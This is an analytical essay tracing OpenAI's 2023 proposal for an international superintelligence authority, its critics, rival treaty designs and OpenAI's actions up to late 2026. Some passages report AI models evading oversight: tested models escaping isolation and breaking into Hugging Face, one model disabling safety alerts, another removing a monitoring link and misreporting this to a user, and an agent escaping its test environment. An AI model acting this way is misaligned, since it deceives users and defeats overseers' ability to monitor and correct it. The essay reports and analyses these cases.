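The missing figure is a serious problem. Peace Research Center Prague (2024) argued that a significant quantity of compute would keep changing because, as Altman had told the Senate, algorithms improve. Eight kilograms of plutonium is no more dangerous now than it was in 1977, but an AI inspectorate would have to keep lowering its threshold and would have more developers to inspect each time.

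Copying is even harder to police. Copying a finished model leaves the original in place, so a recount would not reveal the theft as it would with stolen plutonium. Inspectors could therefore control the making of a dangerous model much better than its spread, which may be why the founders included levels of security among their proposed authority's powers.

### The nuclear specialists object

Several people who worked on AI, including Marcus and the AI ethics specialist Rumman Chowdhury, wanted to govern AI the way nuclear technology is governed. But several people who had worked on nuclear weapons advised against this, according to an essay published by CIRSD, a think tank in Belgrade.

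Yasmin Afina and Patricia Lewis wrote one of the fullest objections for Chatham House, a London policy institute, in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (2023). They argued that nuclear weapons require particular materials that leave measurable traces, so the weapons can be controlled by controlling the materials. AI is software with countless uses, and developers already give much of it away, so Afina and Lewis concluded that it would be difficult, if not impossible, to contain. They preferred a regulator like the US Food and Drug Administration, with staged releases, audits and risk assessments for each product. For international work, they suggested a body like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change or the International Telecommunication Union, which regularly revises its rules as technology changes.

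The critics are right about finished models, but the founders wanted to supervise the few most advanced projects, not contain finished models. Their post exempts weaker systems, and Altman conceded in Paris that nobody could stop those from spreading. Afina and Lewis themselves acknowledge that training can take heavy investment and supercomputers. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists argues for tracking advanced chips because, like enriched uranium, they are a finite physical input that few actors have enough of. Even AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, which finds no true counterpart to plutonium in AI, treats chips as the closest equivalent. The plan could therefore work as long as the most dangerous models need enough hardware to be noticed, but nobody knows how long that will be.

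"Governance of superintelligence" called for "something like an IAEA". The loose wording matters because the IAEA's safeguards are mainly meant to keep countries without nuclear weapons from getting them. An exact copy would inspect countries that have no superintelligence project and largely leave the leaders alone. The founders wanted to inspect the leaders, which is more useful but much harder to get Washington and Beijing to accept.

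Stewart was more concerned with politics. He had learned from the nuclear field that states act together only once they agree that a threat is credible and what it is. He thought nobody had yet established a credible path by which AI could destroy the world. Hiroshima had made the nuclear threat clear, yet the IAEA was founded only twelve years later. The founders' "eventually" leaves time for states to agree, but they did not explain what would bring agreement about. Chatham House (2026) has since judged coordination "close to impossible" under current conditions and advised governments to prepare for a crisis that might change them. If that is right, the authority would be created only after the first disaster, which the founders argued would be too late for an existential risk.

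Suppose that states do sign. Akash Wasil, then at the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, looked at what happens when one of them cheats. In *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* (2024) he examined the IAEA and its counterpart for chemical weapons, the OPCW:

- **Iran.** Whistleblowers exposed a secret nuclear programme. IAEA inspectors then confirmed that Iran had broken its obligations, and the Security Council's sanctions led to a deal that took effect in 2016. The United States left it two years later.
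- **Syria.** In 2021 the OPCW found that Syria had violated the ban on chemical weapons and suspended its privileges. Russia, which has a veto, backed Syria in the Security Council, and stronger penalties failed.
- **Russia.** In 2024 the United States concluded that Russian troops had used chemical weapons in Ukraine. Russia lost its OPCW seat and faced American sanctions, but the OPCW opened no official investigation.

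Inspection mostly worked in these cases once somebody knew where to look, but punishment depended on what the great powers wanted. This is a bigger problem for AI than for chemical weapons, because the two countries with the most advanced AI, the United States and China, both have a veto in the Security Council. If an AI authority reported to the council, both could block their own punishment, even though the authority would mainly be meant to regulate them.

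Wasil still thinks inspectors are worth having because they produce findings that other governments trust. An agreement also does not have to last forever to be useful. If it held for 10, 30 or 50 years, researchers could use the time to learn how to build superintelligence safely. This is a better defence than the founders gave, but it works only if someone does the research during those years.

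Mike Watson of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank in Washington, was the harshest critic. If the alarmists are right and try an IAEA-style solution, he wrote in June 2023, "then we're already doomed". Afina and Lewis, however, call the agency's safeguards extraordinarily successful except in Iraq in the late 1980s, and say that it helped to reverse the violations it found everywhere but in North Korea. But a few failures over several decades are tolerable only because a country that gets the bomb does not thereby end the world. Watson has a point if a single hidden superintelligence could do so. OpenAI's founders could answer that imperfect inspectors would still catch more projects than no inspectors at all. Altman was still making the comparison in New Delhi in February 2026, according to AFP's *OpenAI's Altman says world 'urgently' needs AI regulation* (2026).

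### Later designs

Researchers soon tried to specify what the founders had left vague. In July 2023, *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, by Ho and colleagues, described four bodies: one to build scientific consensus, one to set standards and possibly monitor compliance, one to spread access to the technology, and one to bring researchers together on safety. Miles Brundage of OpenAI, whom the founders had thanked in their post, was a co-author. The design differs from OpenAI's mainly in offering poorer countries something in return for joining. The IAEA does this by promoting civilian nuclear power, but the authority the founders proposed had no equivalent.

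The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) doubted that anyone would get to design the system and predicted several overlapping institutions instead of a single agency. The UN's scientific panel fits that forecast fairly well.

The most detailed plan comes from people who want to stop superintelligence, at least for now. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a treaty for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian nonprofit, and presented it at a 2026 conference on safe and ethical AI. The United States and China would lead a coalition and sit on its executive council. The treaty would sort training runs by size:

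- Below 10²² FLOP, developers could train freely.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, they would need approval and monitoring.
- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, nobody could train a model at all.

The upper limit is low. Training OpenAI's freely downloadable model gpt-oss-120B took about five times as much computing power, by the estimates that Scher and colleagues use. Existing models could stay in use, but nobody could train another on that scale.

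To enforce the limits, governments would locate existing chips through sales records, electricity use, intelligence work and whistleblowers, and track new ones from the factory. Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be kept in a monitored facility. At first, inspectors would need continuing physical access to check whether the chips were running existing models or training new ones. Later, tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips might do some of this checking.

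The cap is so tight because it means a cheat with a legal cluster would need years to train a forbidden model, though they could still train a small unapproved one in secret. An H100 can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second. Sixteen of them, running at half that speed, would reach the lower threshold in about two weeks and the upper one in about four years.

This plan differs from OpenAI's in its methods as well as its aim. The founders imagined an international authority that inspects developers. Scher and colleagues expect little trust between governments, so they would let the United States and China verify each other's compliance independently. They would also ban some research into algorithms to keep the compute limits from becoming less effective over time, a problem for which the founders offered no remedy. But a research ban is harder to verify than a count of chips, and it restricts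 much more of what scientists may do and publish.

### The charge of self-interest

A suspicious reader could say that OpenAI's proposal put strict rules on a product nobody sold and light ones on the products OpenAI was selling. On this view, by the time the strict rules applied, OpenAI would have the lawyers, auditors and secure buildings to comply with them, while a newcomer would have to pay for all of that before earning anything. The leading companies would also help write the tests, since few people outside them understand frontier systems. Marcus had warned the Senate about this kind of regulatory capture. Wadhwa and Gupta (2023), in *Silicon Valley's elites can't be trusted with the future of AI*, expressed a broader distrust and called for an end to the industry leaders' dominance.

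OpenAI answers that the post exempts smaller developers. Altman repeated this in Delhi, where he said global rules should apply to major companies such as Google and OpenAI but not to smaller ones, according to Inc42's *AI An Existential Risk, Need Global Laws To Regulate The Space*. The exemption protects a company only while it stays small, and one that wants to overtake OpenAI must eventually cross the threshold and comply with the full rules. The exemption also appears to cover GPT-4, even though a large developer built it.

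Two points count in OpenAI's favour. Altman had asked for regulation of superhuman AI in early 2015, before OpenAI existed. The proposed limit on yearly growth in frontier AI capability would also probably have hurt the leading company most, since rivals could have caught up while it waited. The second point is weaker if the limit was to begin only near superintelligence, which the post leaves unclear.

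OpenAI's lobbying in Brussels supports the charge that it wanted light rules for products already on sale. It had asked for them in 2022, and in London Altman still called the EU's draft law "over-regulating", according to Verdict. But *TIME*'s account of the lobbying documents contains no request for burdens on competitors, and lighter duties for general-purpose models would have helped OpenAI's rivals too, including small ones. The claim that OpenAI was trying to keep competitors out of its market therefore depends on what licences might do in future.

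### Present harms

Guterres warned in his June speech that generative AI "must not distract us" from the damage digital technology was already doing. Afina and Lewis saw "no hard scientific evidence" of an existential risk from AI and thought hypothetical dangers were distracting the public from documented harm, especially to ethnic minorities and people in developing countries.

It is difficult to show that worry about extinction crowded out worry about present harms. The European Parliament approved its version of the AI Act, which deals largely with present uses, two weeks after Altman and others signed the statement on extinction. The evidence from Britain is more mixed. When MPs asked Sunak about the dangers in July, he began with disruption at work and misuse such as deepfakes, and put existential risk last. But he offered no law on any of them, and he said the government was funding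 its taskforce specifically to focus on safety research in its early phase.

The stronger complaint is about the founders' view that society's usual approaches were adequate for existing systems. Anyone who thinks society has handled social media badly, as Guterres plainly did, will not find that reassuring. Critics can make this complaint and still want inspectors for superintelligence.

### Building it anyway

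People who fear human extinction had the opposite complaint, that OpenAI's founders took the danger seriously but still planned to build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues quote Altman's 2015 description of superhuman AI as "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". They argue that nobody, "including regulators or an international standards body", knows how to give such a system human values, so supervision would not make it safe. In late 2025 tens of thousands of people signed a call to prohibit superintelligence until the public strongly supports building it and scientists broadly agree that developers can do so safely.

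Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a halt would forgo useful technology, give up the American lead and open some paths to authoritarian abuse, and that the political will for it does not yet exist. The founders could fairly say that their own plan would require less of governments, though it is not clear that it would require much less. If no test can show that a superintelligence is safe, an honest inspectorate would have to reject every project, and the authority OpenAI proposed would end up enforcing a halt. A less honest inspectorate would approve projects without knowing whether they were safe.

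## What OpenAI did about the proposal from July 2023 to December 2026

The founders had called for safety research, public input and voluntary first steps by companies. OpenAI could begin all three without waiting for governments to act, and it began them within ten weeks of the post.

### The Superalignment team

On 5 July 2023 OpenAI announced Superalignment, a research team led by Sutskever and Jan Leike, the company's head of alignment. Alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. The team had four years to solve the core technical problems of controlling a superintelligence, and OpenAI promised it 20% of the compute the company had secured by then. The team planned to build an AI system about as good at alignment research as a person and have it do most of that research. People would still need to check the research, even when the system was smarter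 than they were.

In December 2023 the team published an experiment on this problem, using a weak model in place of the human supervisor and a strong one in place of the superintelligence. The researchers trained a model at the level of GPT-2, released in 2019, to label examples, then trained GPT-4 on those labels, mistakes included. If GPT-4 had only copied the labels, it would have done no better than the weaker model. On language tasks it came close to the level of GPT-3.5 once the researchers adjusted the training to favor GPT-4's own answers when it confidently disagreed with the labels. The method worked less well for predicting which chatbot answers people prefer. The experiment also didn't cover a model that has a reason to mislead its supervisor, which is the case that worries people about superintelligence.

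The founders split in November 2023. Sutskever voted with the board majority to dismiss Altman, and Brockman resigned in protest. Altman and Brockman returned within days. Sutskever announced his departure on 14 May 2024, Leike left the same week, and OpenAI dissolved the team after ten months.

Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", as quoted in Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024). *Fortune* reported that the team had never received the promised compute and that the company had repeatedly turned down its requests. Altman and Brockman answered Leike in a joint statement, carried in Neowin's *Sam Altman and Greg Brockman issue response to Jan Leike's safety concerns*, that there was "no proven playbook for how to navigate the path to AGI" and that practical experience would help. They also listed their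 early call for international governance of AGI among the company's safety achievements.

OpenAI continued alignment research in other teams. But the proposal in the 2023 post depended on someone finding out what a safe superintelligence would look like. The team set up to do that lost both its leaders and, if *Fortune*'s sources were right, never received the computing power it had been promised.

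### Asking the public

Three days after the post, OpenAI offered ten grants of $100,000 each for experiments in deciding democratically how AI should behave. Nearly 1,000 teams from 113 countries applied. The winners tried methods such as online deliberation and having participants write rules from example cases. In January 2024 OpenAI reported that people's views could change from one day to the next, that participants were hard to recruit across the digital divide, and that a single agreed answer could hide a minority's objections.

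OpenAI then formed a small team to build public input into its models. In August 2025 it published a survey of about 1,000 people, compared their preferences with its rules for model behaviour, and changed some of the rules. This is more than most companies have done, but OpenAI chose the questions and decided which answers to adopt. The people surveyed could not stop a release, so the survey fell short of the public say over deployment that the founders had wanted.

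### Voluntary promises

On 21 July 2023 OpenAI and six other companies promised at the White House to have people inside and outside their companies test models before release, to share information about risks, and to protect unreleased models from theft. Most of these promises covered only models more powerful than those already released, so those did not apply to GPT-4, much as the founders' post had exempted it. Five days later OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety research and sharing good practice.

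These promises correspond to the testing and security parts of the proposal but did not provide for an inspector. The founders had expected companies to begin this way. However, neither the White House commitments nor the Forum included the proposal's yearly limit on capability growth.

The American government went further in October 2023, when President Biden ordered developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP and the results of their safety tests. This was close to the compute tracking the founders had wanted, though it gave no one the power to block a model. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

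### What governments built instead

At Bletchley Park in November 2023, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that frontier AI could cause "catastrophic" harm. Britain and the United States set up government AI safety institutes to test advanced models, and other countries followed. In August 2024, OpenAI agreed to give the US institute access to its major new models before and after release. The institutes depend on such agreements and cannot require access to a model or block its release.

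In September 2024, an advisory body appointed by Guterres recommended against creating a world agency for the time being. It thought governments might need an institution with verification and enforcement powers if the risks became more serious and more concentrated. The founders had also proposed an authority for the future rather than the present, so the two positions were closer than they look. In August 2025 the General Assembly created the scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a regular meeting of governments and other interested groups. Both met in Geneva in July 2026.

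The UN bodies have none of the five powers on the founders' list. The safety institutes test models, but only with the developer's consent.

The European Commission is the closest thing to the proposed authority. Under the EU AI Act, a developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP normally has to assess and reduce severe risks, report serious incidents and secure the model. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand access to such a model, appoint independent experts to evaluate it, restrict or withdraw it from the European market, and fine the developer. Together these amount to some version of all five proposed powers, though only for models offered in Europe. Outside estimates put GPT-4 above the threshold, so the law also covers models that the founders wanted to exempt. The law grew out of the draft that Altman had criticised in London.

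### From licences to light rules

OpenAI became less supportive of compulsory rules. In August 2024 it opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans, be able to shut a model down, and hire outside auditors. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, argued that the federal government should handle such risks because they concern national security. Scott Wiener, the senator behind the bill, replied that Kwon had not criticised a single provision. Two former OpenAI researchers, William Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo, complained that Altman had called for regulation but opposed it once it was proposed. OpenAI said that they had misrepresented its position. The governor vetoed the bill in September.

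Kwon's argument is consistent with the founders' post, which proposed national and then international rules for the most dangerous systems. Altman's Senate testimony in May 2025 weakened the argument, because the rules under discussion there were federal. When Senator Ted Cruz asked how harmful a European-style system of prior approval would be for the United States, Altman said it would be "disastrous". Two years earlier he had asked senators for licences and compulsory tests before release.

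It seems more likely that Altman's answer changed because politicians in Washington wanted to hear something different and competition from China had grown than because he thought AGI was still some way off. That belief could reconcile his two answers, since the licences proposed in 2023 were for systems approaching AGI. But in January 2025 he had written that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI.

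OpenAI was more ambivalent in its November 2025 policy paper, *AI progress and recommendations*. If AI spread like earlier technologies, the company wanted little new regulation. If superintelligence arrived at unprecedented speed, it expected ordinary regulation to achieve little and thought companies would probably have to work closely with governments and safety institutes in several countries. OpenAI wrote that nobody should deploy a superintelligence without being able to align and control it. It proposed shared standards among the leading laboratories, but no inspectorate.

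Altman hinted at the older idea again in April 2026. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) expected periods in which OpenAI would have to work with governments, "international agencies" and other AGI projects to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further with our work", which implies that OpenAI might pause. He also wanted democratic processes to settle key decisions about AI, and reserved the company's right to change its principles as it learned more.

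### The idea returns

On 13 May 2026 Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, backed an international AI body that the United States would lead and China would join. The subject came up again at a G7 lunch on 17 June and in an article by Altman in the *Financial Times* on 1 July. It became more pressing later that month, when models that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability, with reduced safeguards, got around the controls meant to isolate them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI described the incident in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, where it also promised proposals for "pacing the frontier" through joint action by laboratories and governments.

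Jakub Pachocki, who had succeeded Sutskever as chief scientist, called for international coordination on 6 September in *An Alien Mind* (2026). One of his concerns was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do more and more of the work of developing their successors. Two weeks later the company published *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, a plan for the United States to lead the writing of global standards through its Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the renamed American safety institute. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards*, the standards could cover three areas:

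- how to measure progress towards self-improvement, including how much research inside a company runs without people
- which automated research should trigger immediate human review
- how to classify and report incidents, with common levels of severity

OpenAI wrote that these standards "would not be licenses, mandatory prerelease review, or approval requirements", and that each government would decide whether to adopt them. It named aviation as a model. This plan is much weaker than the authority it had proposed in 2023.

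Altman took the plan to the UN Security Council on 23 September, at a meeting briefed by executives from three leading AI companies (Reuters, *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*, 2026). Altman said that no level of catastrophic risk was acceptable, whether people put it at 10% or 0.1%, and that companies should not train a model without a strong case that it would stay under human control. He wanted common standards so that countries could compare evidence and verify compliance (Stanciuc, *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*, 2026). He also called for secure channels through which governments and technical experts could share information about new threats (Xinhua, *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI*, 2026).

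The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, co-chair of the UN scientific panel, spoke before Altman and called for licensing of frontier AI (details in Stanciuc's *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*). Altman said he largely agreed with Bengio, but OpenAI's paper had ruled out licensing two days earlier.

### Three routes

In October, Altman told employees about three ways the industry might develop AI safely, according to The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI*. The report relies on two people who knew what was said at the meeting, so the wording is second-hand. The Chinese business site Huxiu described the report in detail in *奥特曼内部讲话曝光* (2026).

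Altman preferred the first route, an international body like the IAEA. The second, which he named after Demis Hassabis, would merge the leading laboratories or put their most advanced work into one institution, somewhat like the physics laboratory CERN. He called the third route very bad. In it, one company would use self-improving AI to get so far ahead that it could deny everyone else computing power or "melt" their chips. He named this route after Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who had once used burning the world's chips as an example of how drastic an act might be needed, without recommending it.

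The first two were already in the 2023 post, as the authority and the joint government project. The new element was a deadline. Altman wanted OpenAI to decide within a year which route to promote. He also said that both depended on large-scale coordination and that OpenAI could not let competitors gain on it while it waited. Every rival can reason the same way, so an international body would have to bind all of them at once. Altman's remark helps explain why he wants such a body and why OpenAI had not adopted the body's rules alone.

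OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were closer to completing a smaller scheme, an American industry body provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which they planned to launch in late 2026 or early 2027. It would support independent evaluators working inside the companies, but the founders disagreed over whether it should test models itself or leave that to others.

OpenAI had already begun to admit outsiders, signing agreements on 16 November with four independent assessors. They included METR and Apollo Research, which test AI models for dangerous abilities and behaviour. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but objected that the terms fell short of Altman's pledge in September to give evaluators the same access as employees. These agreements were the closest OpenAI came in these years to the inspections and audits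 described in the 2023 post, although the company still chose the assessors and agreed the terms with them.

### The post of 30 November 2026

Altman and Brockman returned to the subject in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on the fourth anniversary of ChatGPT's release. They argue that AI should give people as much power over their own lives as possible, which they see as a reason both to keep building it and to limit "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people".

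They propose two principles. The first limits how far AI may exceed people, though the limit can rise as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. The second requires a developer to show that its safeguards are sufficient before it passes each new capability threshold. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Two recent incidents had given OpenAI reason to worry about monitoring. In early October, one of its models switched off automatic safety alerts while repairing an internal system. Three days later, another removed a link to the monitoring software and gave a user a false account of what it had done.

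To measure capability they suggest perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. At each point in a text, a language model gives a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word. Perplexity combines the probabilities *p* that it gave to the *N* words that actually came next:

perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p*)

Suppose a model gave the three words of a text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The geometric mean of these probabilities is 1/4, so the perplexity is 4. This is the same uncertainty as in a choice among four equally likely words. A perfect predictor would score 1, so lower is better.

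Pachocki had made the case for this measure a week earlier and published OpenAI's own scores, although this let competitors see where the company stood. He wanted to use the score of the base model, before the training that turns it into an assistant. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thought perplexity was a good candidate for one of several measures. He also quoted a METR employee who doubted that it was exactly right for pacing but thought it much better than compute alone, because much of the recent progress comes from using compute more efficiently. A better algorithm lowers perplexity even on the same number of chips.

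Perplexity has its own weaknesses as a basis for rules. Two developers' scores are comparable only if both use the same text and count its words the same way, and a developer could cheat by training on the test. The base model's score also doesn't reflect abilities a system gains later by learning to reason or use tools, and it doesn't show how clever a model is relative to people. Researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found in 2022 that even fairly small language models predicted text better than people did, though those models were far less capable at most work. Somebody would therefore have to establish separately which score corresponds to which danger, or to the point at which monitoring fails.

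Checking a model's perplexity would also be harder in practice, because an inspector would have to run the model, which requires deeper access to a laboratory than counting chips does.

| | Post of May 2023 | Post of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A project passes a threshold of capability or resources; separately, a possible yearly limit on growth | A model is about to pass one of a series of thresholds, the first tied to human monitoring |
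| Measure | Capability, or resources such as compute | Perplexity |
| Who checks | An international authority | Not stated |
| Sanctions | Limits on deployment; nothing for defying them | Not stated |
| Role of states | Possible joint project, national rules, support for the authority | Countries have a growing stake in AI, but the limits are for laboratories to agree |
| Reason for building | A better quality of life; stopping would be risky and difficult | Human empowerment, science, medicine and national security |

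The 2026 post is more specific than the 2023 one about measurement and about what a developer must do before going further. The 2023 post proposed a yearly limit on growth, whereas under the 2026 proposal a developer would have to wait until it had good evidence and could then move quickly. This fits Altman's earlier objection to calendar-based pauses. The 2026 post is weaker on enforcement because it includes no equivalent of the authority proposed in 2023, even though Altman had reportedly told his staff only weeks before that he favoured one.

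The founders had warned against trying to stop the development of superintelligence, but Altman and Brockman now write that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future. They want every frontier laboratory to make the same commitment. They cite OpenAI's September pause in training its most capable models, after an agent escaped its test environment, as proof that the company will accept a competitive disadvantage. They want shared rules so that careful laboratories do not fall behind.

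Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, a commentary with the same title as the post, called the post a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That criticism fits the first principle, since Altman and Brockman give no figure for the limit and let it rise. The second principle could stop a developer that has no good evidence of safety, but only if somebody else judges the evidence. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, mocked Altman for worrying about a pace that he helps to set. On the same day, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve its security and alignment. He also promised to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, though he had previously called for 60 days.
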